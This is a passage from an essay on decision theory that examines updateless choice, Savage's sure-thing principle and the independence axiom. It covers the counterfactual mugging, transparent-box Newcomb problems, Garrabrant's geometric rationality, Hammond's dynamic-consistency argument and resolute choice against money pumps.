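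P2 does not contain the further rule, since Savage's postulates do not mention time or knowledge. But Savage relied on something like it when he argued for P2. He thought that, on any reasonable interpretation, your preference between acts if you knew that an event obtained could not depend on what the acts yield outside that event. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, finds the same step in Savage's case for updating by Bayes' rule, where Savage equates a person's preferences after an event has occurred with her preferences given that event. The updateless agent denies that these preferences are always the same, so she keeps P2 but rejects part of Savage's argument for it.

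Someone who refuses to pay does not violate P2 either. Before the toss she prefers paying to refusing, and afterwards she prefers refusing, but each ranking satisfies P2 by itself. If she is at fault, it is for not carrying out the plan she preferred earlier.

### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box if you saw it was full. You see that it is full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

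The businessman's reasoning is a flawed defense of them because your policy affects whether you are likely to see a full box or an empty one. On that reasoning, your policy should be to take both boxes, since you would do better taking both whether the box you saw was full or empty.

| Policy | Predictor accurate (99%) | Predictor inaccurate (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box if it is full, both if it is empty | sees a full box, gets $1,000,000 | sees an empty box, gets $1,000 |
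| Take both boxes in either case | sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | sees a full box, gets $1,001,000 |

The first policy is worth $990,010 and the second $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general calculation, in which the agent takes both boxes with probability q when it sees an empty one. Taking one box when it is full is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990q. (They misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".) Setting q = 1 gives the values for the two policies in the table.

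With these states, "the box is full" refers to a different event under each policy. Under the first policy you see a full box when the predictor is accurate, and under the second when she is inaccurate. P2 requires comparing the two policies on the same set of states, and the premise "both boxes are better given a full box" does not do this. In the mugging, by contrast, the coin lands heads or tails whatever your policy is, and heads does favour refusing.

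Taking one box here can be justified without subjunctive dependence, although a causal theorist may insist that the contents of the box are the state, as in the original Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues show that updateless CDT also takes one box, because in their diagram the agent's policy causally influences the prediction. In their classification, all three updateless theories take one box and all three updateful theories take both. Which notion of dependence a theory uses matters in a different problem, where two copies of the same program must each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Both versions of CDT refuse, and the other four theories cooperate.

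The problem is coherent only if the predictor forecasts how you would respond to a full box, rather than simply what you will do. Otherwise an agent could falsify every prediction by taking one box when the second box is empty and both when it is full. Even in the coherent version, the reasoning required under FDT is odd, because someone who sees a full box must evaluate taking both by imagining a scenario in which the box she sees is probably empty.

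Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. When you arrive, you have nothing to gain by paying. Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, even though the two cases match if survival is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions are a poor guide. They also note that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before meeting the transparent boxes, since seeing the money will cost her a fortune. This conflicts with the usual view among economists that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for having more information.

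### Look before you leap

Savage counted a whole plan as a single act. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and built his theory on the first. Taken to the extreme, the first proverb means that a person makes only one decision, which is how to live. Savage rejected this extreme because even a picnic or a game of chess involves too many possibilities for anyone to plan for completely. His objection was not that the person might regret the plan if things turned out badly.

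Savage's small worlds make room for both proverbs, since people look before they leap within the small world they have marked off and cross other bridges when they come to them. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his $1,000. Jones may treat these as three certain outcomes, even though his enjoyment of the convertible depends on whether he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and he would rather have kept the money if a relative fell ill. So a consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain consequences in the larger one, and a state in the small world is a set of states of the larger world. Savage could not give precise rules for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgment.

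In the mugging, if your small world contains both sides of the coin, the best policy is to pay. If you start deliberating when Omega asks for the money, and consider only what can happen from then on, your small world contains only heads and the best plan is to refuse. Savage described the grand plan as covering a person's life "at least from now on", which seems to favour refusing. He supports choosing whole policies, but he does not say that you should choose them as if you had not yet learned anything.

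Binmore connects the retreat to small worlds with how people become consistent. In his account, a person starts with snap judgments about what she would believe after each possible piece of news, then revises them until they are consistent. She can finish only if her world is small enough for her to consider every possibility in advance. Once she has finished, Binmore thinks, it would be irrational for news to change her mind about which of two events is more likely. In a larger world, she may face something she had not properly considered, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and then she would be foolish not to think again.

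Binmore's point is also a problem for updateless choice, though he does not discuss predictors. Dai's AI can work out its best response when an input arrives, without tabulating responses in advance, but it still needs weights for all the ways the world might have been. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the probability of meeting No-mega is p and the probability of meeting Omega is 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but an updateless agent has to decide how likely No-mega was, perhaps without having considered it before.

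### Independence among complete plans

Benja Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, argues that someone choosing among complete plans should also satisfy the independence axiom, the counterpart of P2 for lotteries with given probabilities. By this axiom, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero,

A is preferred to B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is preferred to pB + (1 − p)C.

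Fallenstein wondered why it should matter what you would choose in situations you will never face. Her answer is that a perfect reasoner could list a response to every conceivable situation in a lookup table. The reasoner's only choice would then be which table to use.

Her example is a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $10,000, a winning bet on tails pays $100, and a losing bet pays $1 either way. There is a 3% chance that Omega will be called away, in which case the game is cancelled and you get a science fiction book instead. If you knew that Omega was staying, you would bet on heads, and if you knew that Omega was leaving, you would not care how you bet. Since your bet does not influence whether Omega leaves, you should bet on heads.

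Fallenstein compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would not make it less likely, you should already consider it more likely than you do. The axiom applies the same rule to how attractive you find a plan. The comparison explains the axiom better than it justifies it. Probabilities obey the rule because your present probability is an average of your possible probabilities after the experiment, but a critic of independence disputes that a plan's attractiveness is also an average. The bet is more persuasive, since few people would want the choice of book to affect how they bet on the coin.

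Fallenstein also considers a parent who can give an old car to either of two children and does not mind which, but would rather toss a coin than decide. This preference seems to violate independence. She replies that getting the car after a coin toss is a different outcome from getting it by the parent's decision. She asks whether the parent would be just as happy to consult an eccentric former teacher whose answer was equally hard to predict. If not, the parent cares about how the choice is made, and the description of the outcomes should include that.

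Fallenstein's argument does not require an agent to choose again after an observation. An updateless agent can therefore accept all of it when she ranks lookup tables and still pay Omega on heads. Fallenstein wrote the post to prepare for a series on updateless reasoning.

### The branch that did not happen

A critic can accept all of this and still ask why anyone should give up $100 for the sake of an outcome that did not happen. Nesov even stipulates that there is no parallel universe, or none worth caring about, in which the coin landed the other way. You know that you will not get the $10,000, whether or not you pay.

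Several commenters on Nesov's post answer that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when asked. But you can want a disposition before the toss and want to be rid of it afterwards. According to cousin_it, an updateless agent does not even notice which way the coin fell. She cares about two universes whose weights never change, and her decision has consequences in both. This describes an updateless agent accurately but gives no one else a reason to become one.

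Another commenter offers a more realistic case. Two lottery tickets are left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money to buy one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back. A different commenter replies that you have a friendship to protect with Bob but not with Omega.

A symmetrical version of the mugging makes a stronger case for paying, because nobody has to accept a real loss for an imaginary gain. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. The sure-thing principle, applied to these two policies, favours paying. Yet after either result you would keep an extra $100 by refusing, so anyone who acts on their conditional preferences will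 refuse whichever way the coin lands. The critic can still reply that, once the coin has landed heads, what you would have done on tails is already settled, and paying now cannot change it.

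## The case for giving up the sure-thing principle, and the replies

An updateless agent can rank her policies by expected utility, but some defenders of updateless choice doubt that she has any reason to. They reject P2 or the independence axiom, and their argument began with a puzzle about copies.

### Two copies and three buttons

Wei Dai posted *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* in 2009, about two months before *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. One of the vaccines works, but you do not know which. You want at least one of you to be immune,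 so you press C.

| Original gets | Copy gets | Is one of you sure to be immune? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | no |
| B | A | yes |
| A | B | yes |
| B | B | no |

You want the original to get A if the copy gets B, and B if the copy gets A. Dai treats "I am the original" as an event with a probability, so these preferences violate independence. They reverse the pattern in the example of Liu's guest, who wanted the two columns to match.

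In a comment, cousin_it restated the puzzle as a game. Two people in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2, each choose between buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if their choices give different numbers. The obvious answer is for both to press "my room number". Dai agreed that game theory handles this version, but pointed out that the solution never uses a probability of being in either room.

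Other commenters replied that Dai had misdescribed the options, because "I get vaccine A" leaves out what the other person gets, which matters to you. They seem to be right, at least about P2. The columns are not events in Savage's sense, because only one of his states obtains, whereas the original and the copy both exist. But the example does show that a probability of being one copy or the other cannot always serve as P(s).

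One commenter gave an example with money. Button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but never pays twice. You press a button, forget doing so, and press again, so you must choose the same way both times. Pressing X is worth $200p in total and pressing Y is worth $150(2p − p²), which is more only if p is below 2/3. Independence does not apply here, even though the size of p seems to decide whether you prefer $150 to $100, because the two buttons offer their prizes at different probabilities. Y's chance of paying on a given press is p(1 − p/2), since this may be your second press and you may already have won.

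Vladimir Nesov thought that Dai's problem affected every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two agents will exist, and each could produce either one unit of what it values or two units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit of what it values if each would produce for itself, but one unit if each would produce for the other. As in the counterfactual mugging, though, an agent can favour the better policy by maximizing expected utility, without violating P2.

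### Worlds ruled out by observation

Scott Garrabrant raised a more sweeping objection in a December 2022 comment, quoted in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), where he called expected utility maximization a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. Garrabrant concluded that the discovery of updateless choice should have led people to give up utility theory.

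This fairly describes Savage's case for P2, which relied on what you would prefer if you knew an event obtained. It describes Fallenstein's argument less well, because her reasoner chooses once among complete lookup tables. However, she too asks how you would bet if you knew Omega was staying.

If Garrabrant is right about all these arguments, an updateless agent may violate P2 without ignoring a good argument, but she still has no reason to violate it. After seeing heads, she can care about the tails world while still valuing each world separately and adding up the results, as the agent who pays Omega does. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point. Dai, also commenting there, calls expected utility in his own theory a placeholder for the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and says that as far as he knows the problem is still open.

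### Fairness between Alice and Bob

Garrabrant does offer a reason, which is fairness. In what he calls geometric rationality, an agent has several utility functions, perhaps because it is a couple or because one person has several kinds of desire. It calculates the expected utility of a gamble by each function, then takes the geometric mean of the results. With two people who count equally, the score is

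√(Alice's expected utility × Bob's expected utility).

Option A gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, and option B gives Alice 0 and Bob 1. A fair coin can decide between them.

| Heads | Tails | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent wants B on heads if tails gives A, but A on heads if tails gives B, which violates P2. This time the columns are states, because the coin lands only one way.

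If the agent instead took the geometric mean within each outcome first and then averaged over the coin, all four rows would score 0, and the agent would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The coin scores well only because the agent gives credit for a chance that Alice or Bob had and lost.

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob's preference for Boston is stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. These utilities fit the story, with California worth 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob:

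| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

They would choose Boston if no job were in prospect, but since one is, they plan on Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already does well in the plan. If the job falls through and someone offers to move them to Boston for a penny, they decline because they are happy with the plan as a whole.

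Bob then has to live in Atlanta because of a job he did not get. A couple with the same tastes who never had a chance of California would be in Boston. Anyone who thinks it foolish to pay Omega for a prize no longer available will probably say that Bob is owed something now, whatever his chances were last week.

### Hammond's argument and the penny switch

Why should a rational person satisfy independence at all? According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an attractive answer is that people who violate the axioms of expected utility make plainly bad choices in problems with several stages. The economist Peter Hammond gave a general argument of this kind in 1988. It has two premises:

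- Dynamic consistency: you carry out later the plan you preferred earlier.
- Separability of the future: at each point you choose only by what can still happen.

Suppose you prefer A to B when those are your only options, but prefer a p chance of B to a p chance of A when the rest of the probability goes to C. Now suppose the chance event happens before you choose, so that with probability p you get to choose between A and B, and otherwise you get C. Before the event, you prefer the plan of choosing B. If you do get to choose, separability requires you to choose A because C is no longer possible, but dynamic consistency requires you to follow your plan and choose B. You cannot do both, so anyone who meets both conditions in every such problem must satisfy independence.

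In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky turned a version of the Allais choices into a way of losing money. Many people would rather have $2,400 for sure than a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second pair of options is just the first pair with a 34% chance that the game takes place. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the first preference means that

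u($2,400) > (33/34) × u($2,500).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

which contradicts the second preference.

A switch determines which prize the game will offer, and it starts at the sure $2,400. Before the draw that decides whether the game takes place, you pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. The draw determines that the game will go ahead, so you now face a choice between $2,400 for sure and the gamble, and you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the game had been called off, you would have wasted one cent.

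Savage discussed the Allais choices with larger sums and admitted that they had tempted him too. He then wrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had initially preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Looking at the table, he reasoned that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference within either pair, so he needed to consider only the first eleven, where the choice between 1 and 2 is the same as the choice between 3 and 4. He found that he would still take the sure $500,000, so he reversed his preference between gambles 3 and 4 and concluded that he had corrected an error. His account describes how reflection changed one person's preferences, but it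 is not an independent argument for P2, because he relied on P2 when he ignored tickets 12 to 100. Someone who values certainty can see from the same table that only gamble 1 has no chance of paying nothing.

### Sticking to the plan

Someone who never looks ahead loses money to the penny switch. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts that she would move the switch back, so she does not pay to move it. *On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps, but it now includes a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments. He pointed out that, on the usual definition, you fall for a money pump if you knowingly end up paying for something you could have kept for free. For example, a sophisticated chooser would pay extra to have the switch locked on the gamble, or to hear nothing about the draw until it was too late to move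 the switch, although she could get the same result for free by leaving it alone.

Edward McClennen's "resolute" chooser, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, evaluates complete plans at the start, picks the best, and carries it out even if she would choose differently when considering only what can still happen. She keeps dynamic consistency but gives up separability, so Hammond's conclusion does not follow for her. The same is true of an updateless agent, even one that made no plan beforehand.

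An agent can protect herself from a sure loss by choosing a complete plan in advance and carrying it out, even if the rule she uses to rank plans violates independence. This works if she knows every offer that might come and her rule always prefers a plan that does better in every state. Refusing every offer is one of the plans, so the plan she ranks highest cannot leave her worse off in every state than refusing everything would. The guarantee does not cover offers she did not foresee.

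Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, restates his argument in a way that clarifies the disagreement, though he proves no new theorem about independence. He now says that dynamic consistency holds by construction. An agent settles what to do at a decision point only when she arrives there, and she then treats whatever remains as a new problem, so she has no earlier plan to contradict. The argument therefore depends entirely on separability, the assumption that what remains is a new problem, which a resolute chooser denies.

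Thornley cites a dilemma that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises for resolute choice. Suppose the game goes ahead and the resolute chooser leaves the switch on the gamble. If she still prefers the sure $2,400, she is acting against her own preferences, which seems irrational. If she no longer prefers it, her preferences have changed, and she has not shown that her original ones were acceptable.

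*On The Independence Axiom* answers that the resolute chooser's preferences were always about complete plans, and that those preferences have not changed. This reply seems coherent to the extent that "prefers $2,400 to the gamble" describes only what she would choose if nothing else had ever been at stake. But it makes her choice between the same two prizes depend on a draw that is already over. Another commenter objects that giving up separability means taking an option you like less than another available one, which is much the same complaint people make about money pumps. The resolute chooser loses no money, so neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to monetary losses.

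### Looking for a reason to violate P2

If an agent can violate P2 and still avoid money pumps, then money pumps give it no reason to obey P2. *On The Independence Axiom* also claims that violating P2 can be wiser than obeying it. It argues that an agent can reasonably take more risk in the rest of a gamble when the part shared by both gambles is a large safety net, and should be careful when the shared part is worth little.

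A commenter noticed that the Allais choices are the opposite of what a safety net would encourage. People play safe when the shared 89% chance pays a large prize, and take the risk when it pays nothing. The $500,000 on 89 of Savage's tickets also does nothing to cushion a loss if you hold one of the first eleven.

The post's other example is ergodicity economics, a programme developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, under which people should maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth if gains compound, and expected wealth if they add up. The post counts this change of formula as a violation of independence. Commenters replied that the goal may stay the same while circumstances change how best to pursue it. The post's author answered that no single utility function of wealth fits both cases. Even if so, the rule is ordinary expected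 utility within either kind of environment. One critic also pointed out that the post gives no case where a growth maximizer who reconsidered midway would want to abandon the plan but should not.

The post also cites the number of theories that drop independence. Thornley replied that the best known of them, such as prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak, however, defends a theory of this kind as a guide to rational choice. A commenter reports that she compares your possible future selves to the members of a population. If we may prefer a society with less inequality to one with a higher total, perhaps we may also give special weight to the worst-off person we might become.

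This reason to violate P2 resembles Garrabrant's. Dai's 2009 post contains the obvious reply, though Dai was explaining the appeal of independence, not answering Buchak. Dai asked why events in one possible world should affect what you prefer in another "if only one possible world is actual". Only one of your possible future selves will ever exist, whereas the poor and the rich in an unequal society both exist.

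### Finer consequences

Thornley's last objection is that the Allais choices may not violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a sure fortune is more disappointing than getting nothing when you expected nothing. If so, the zeros in gambles 2 and 4 stand for different consequences, and P2 does not apply. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that this move can explain away any pattern of choice, so the axiom would no longer rule anything out.

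The disappointment explanation, at least, can be tested. One commenter suggested offering the Allais choices with the prize going to a charity and the chooser never learning the result. If people still chose the same way, disappointment could not be the reason. Thornley liked the idea and knew of no such study. Another commenter said they would still make the Allais choices for a charity they had in mind, but not for a friend who stood to win $10. That is one person's guess about themselves, but it shows that the appeal to disappointment can turn out to be wrong. Fallenstein's question about the eccentric teacher tests the parent's coin toss in a similar way.

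Fairness is harder to fit into the consequences. One could distinguish "Alice wins after Bob had a fair chance" from "Alice wins", but Savage's theory then requires preferences over an act that yields "Alice wins after Bob had a fair chance" in every state. Bob has no chance under that act, so the description contradicts itself, which makes this case worse than the refreshing swim with no water nearby.

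In the couple's case, with the utilities above, Atlanta is the better fallback if the chance of the California job is above about 22%, and Boston is better if it is below. So the consequence has to record how likely Bob was to get the job, not just that he might have got it. That undercuts Savage's aim of deriving probabilities from preferences, since the probability is now part of the consequence.

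Taken to the limit, the method does make P2 vacuous. Suppose each consequence records everything the act would have yielded in every other state. Then two acts that differ on tails can never have the same consequence on heads. P2 applies only to different acts that agree in some state, so it would never apply to acts that anyone could perform.

Hammond accepts some redescription of this kind. He allows "menu consequences", which depend on what was feasible elsewhere in the decision tree, and says that his earlier results still hold once the set of consequences includes them. He also says that menu consequences allow for preferences, such as those the economist Mark Machina studied, that no expected utility function over the plainer consequences can represent. A person with such preferences can then satisfy the axioms without changing any choices.
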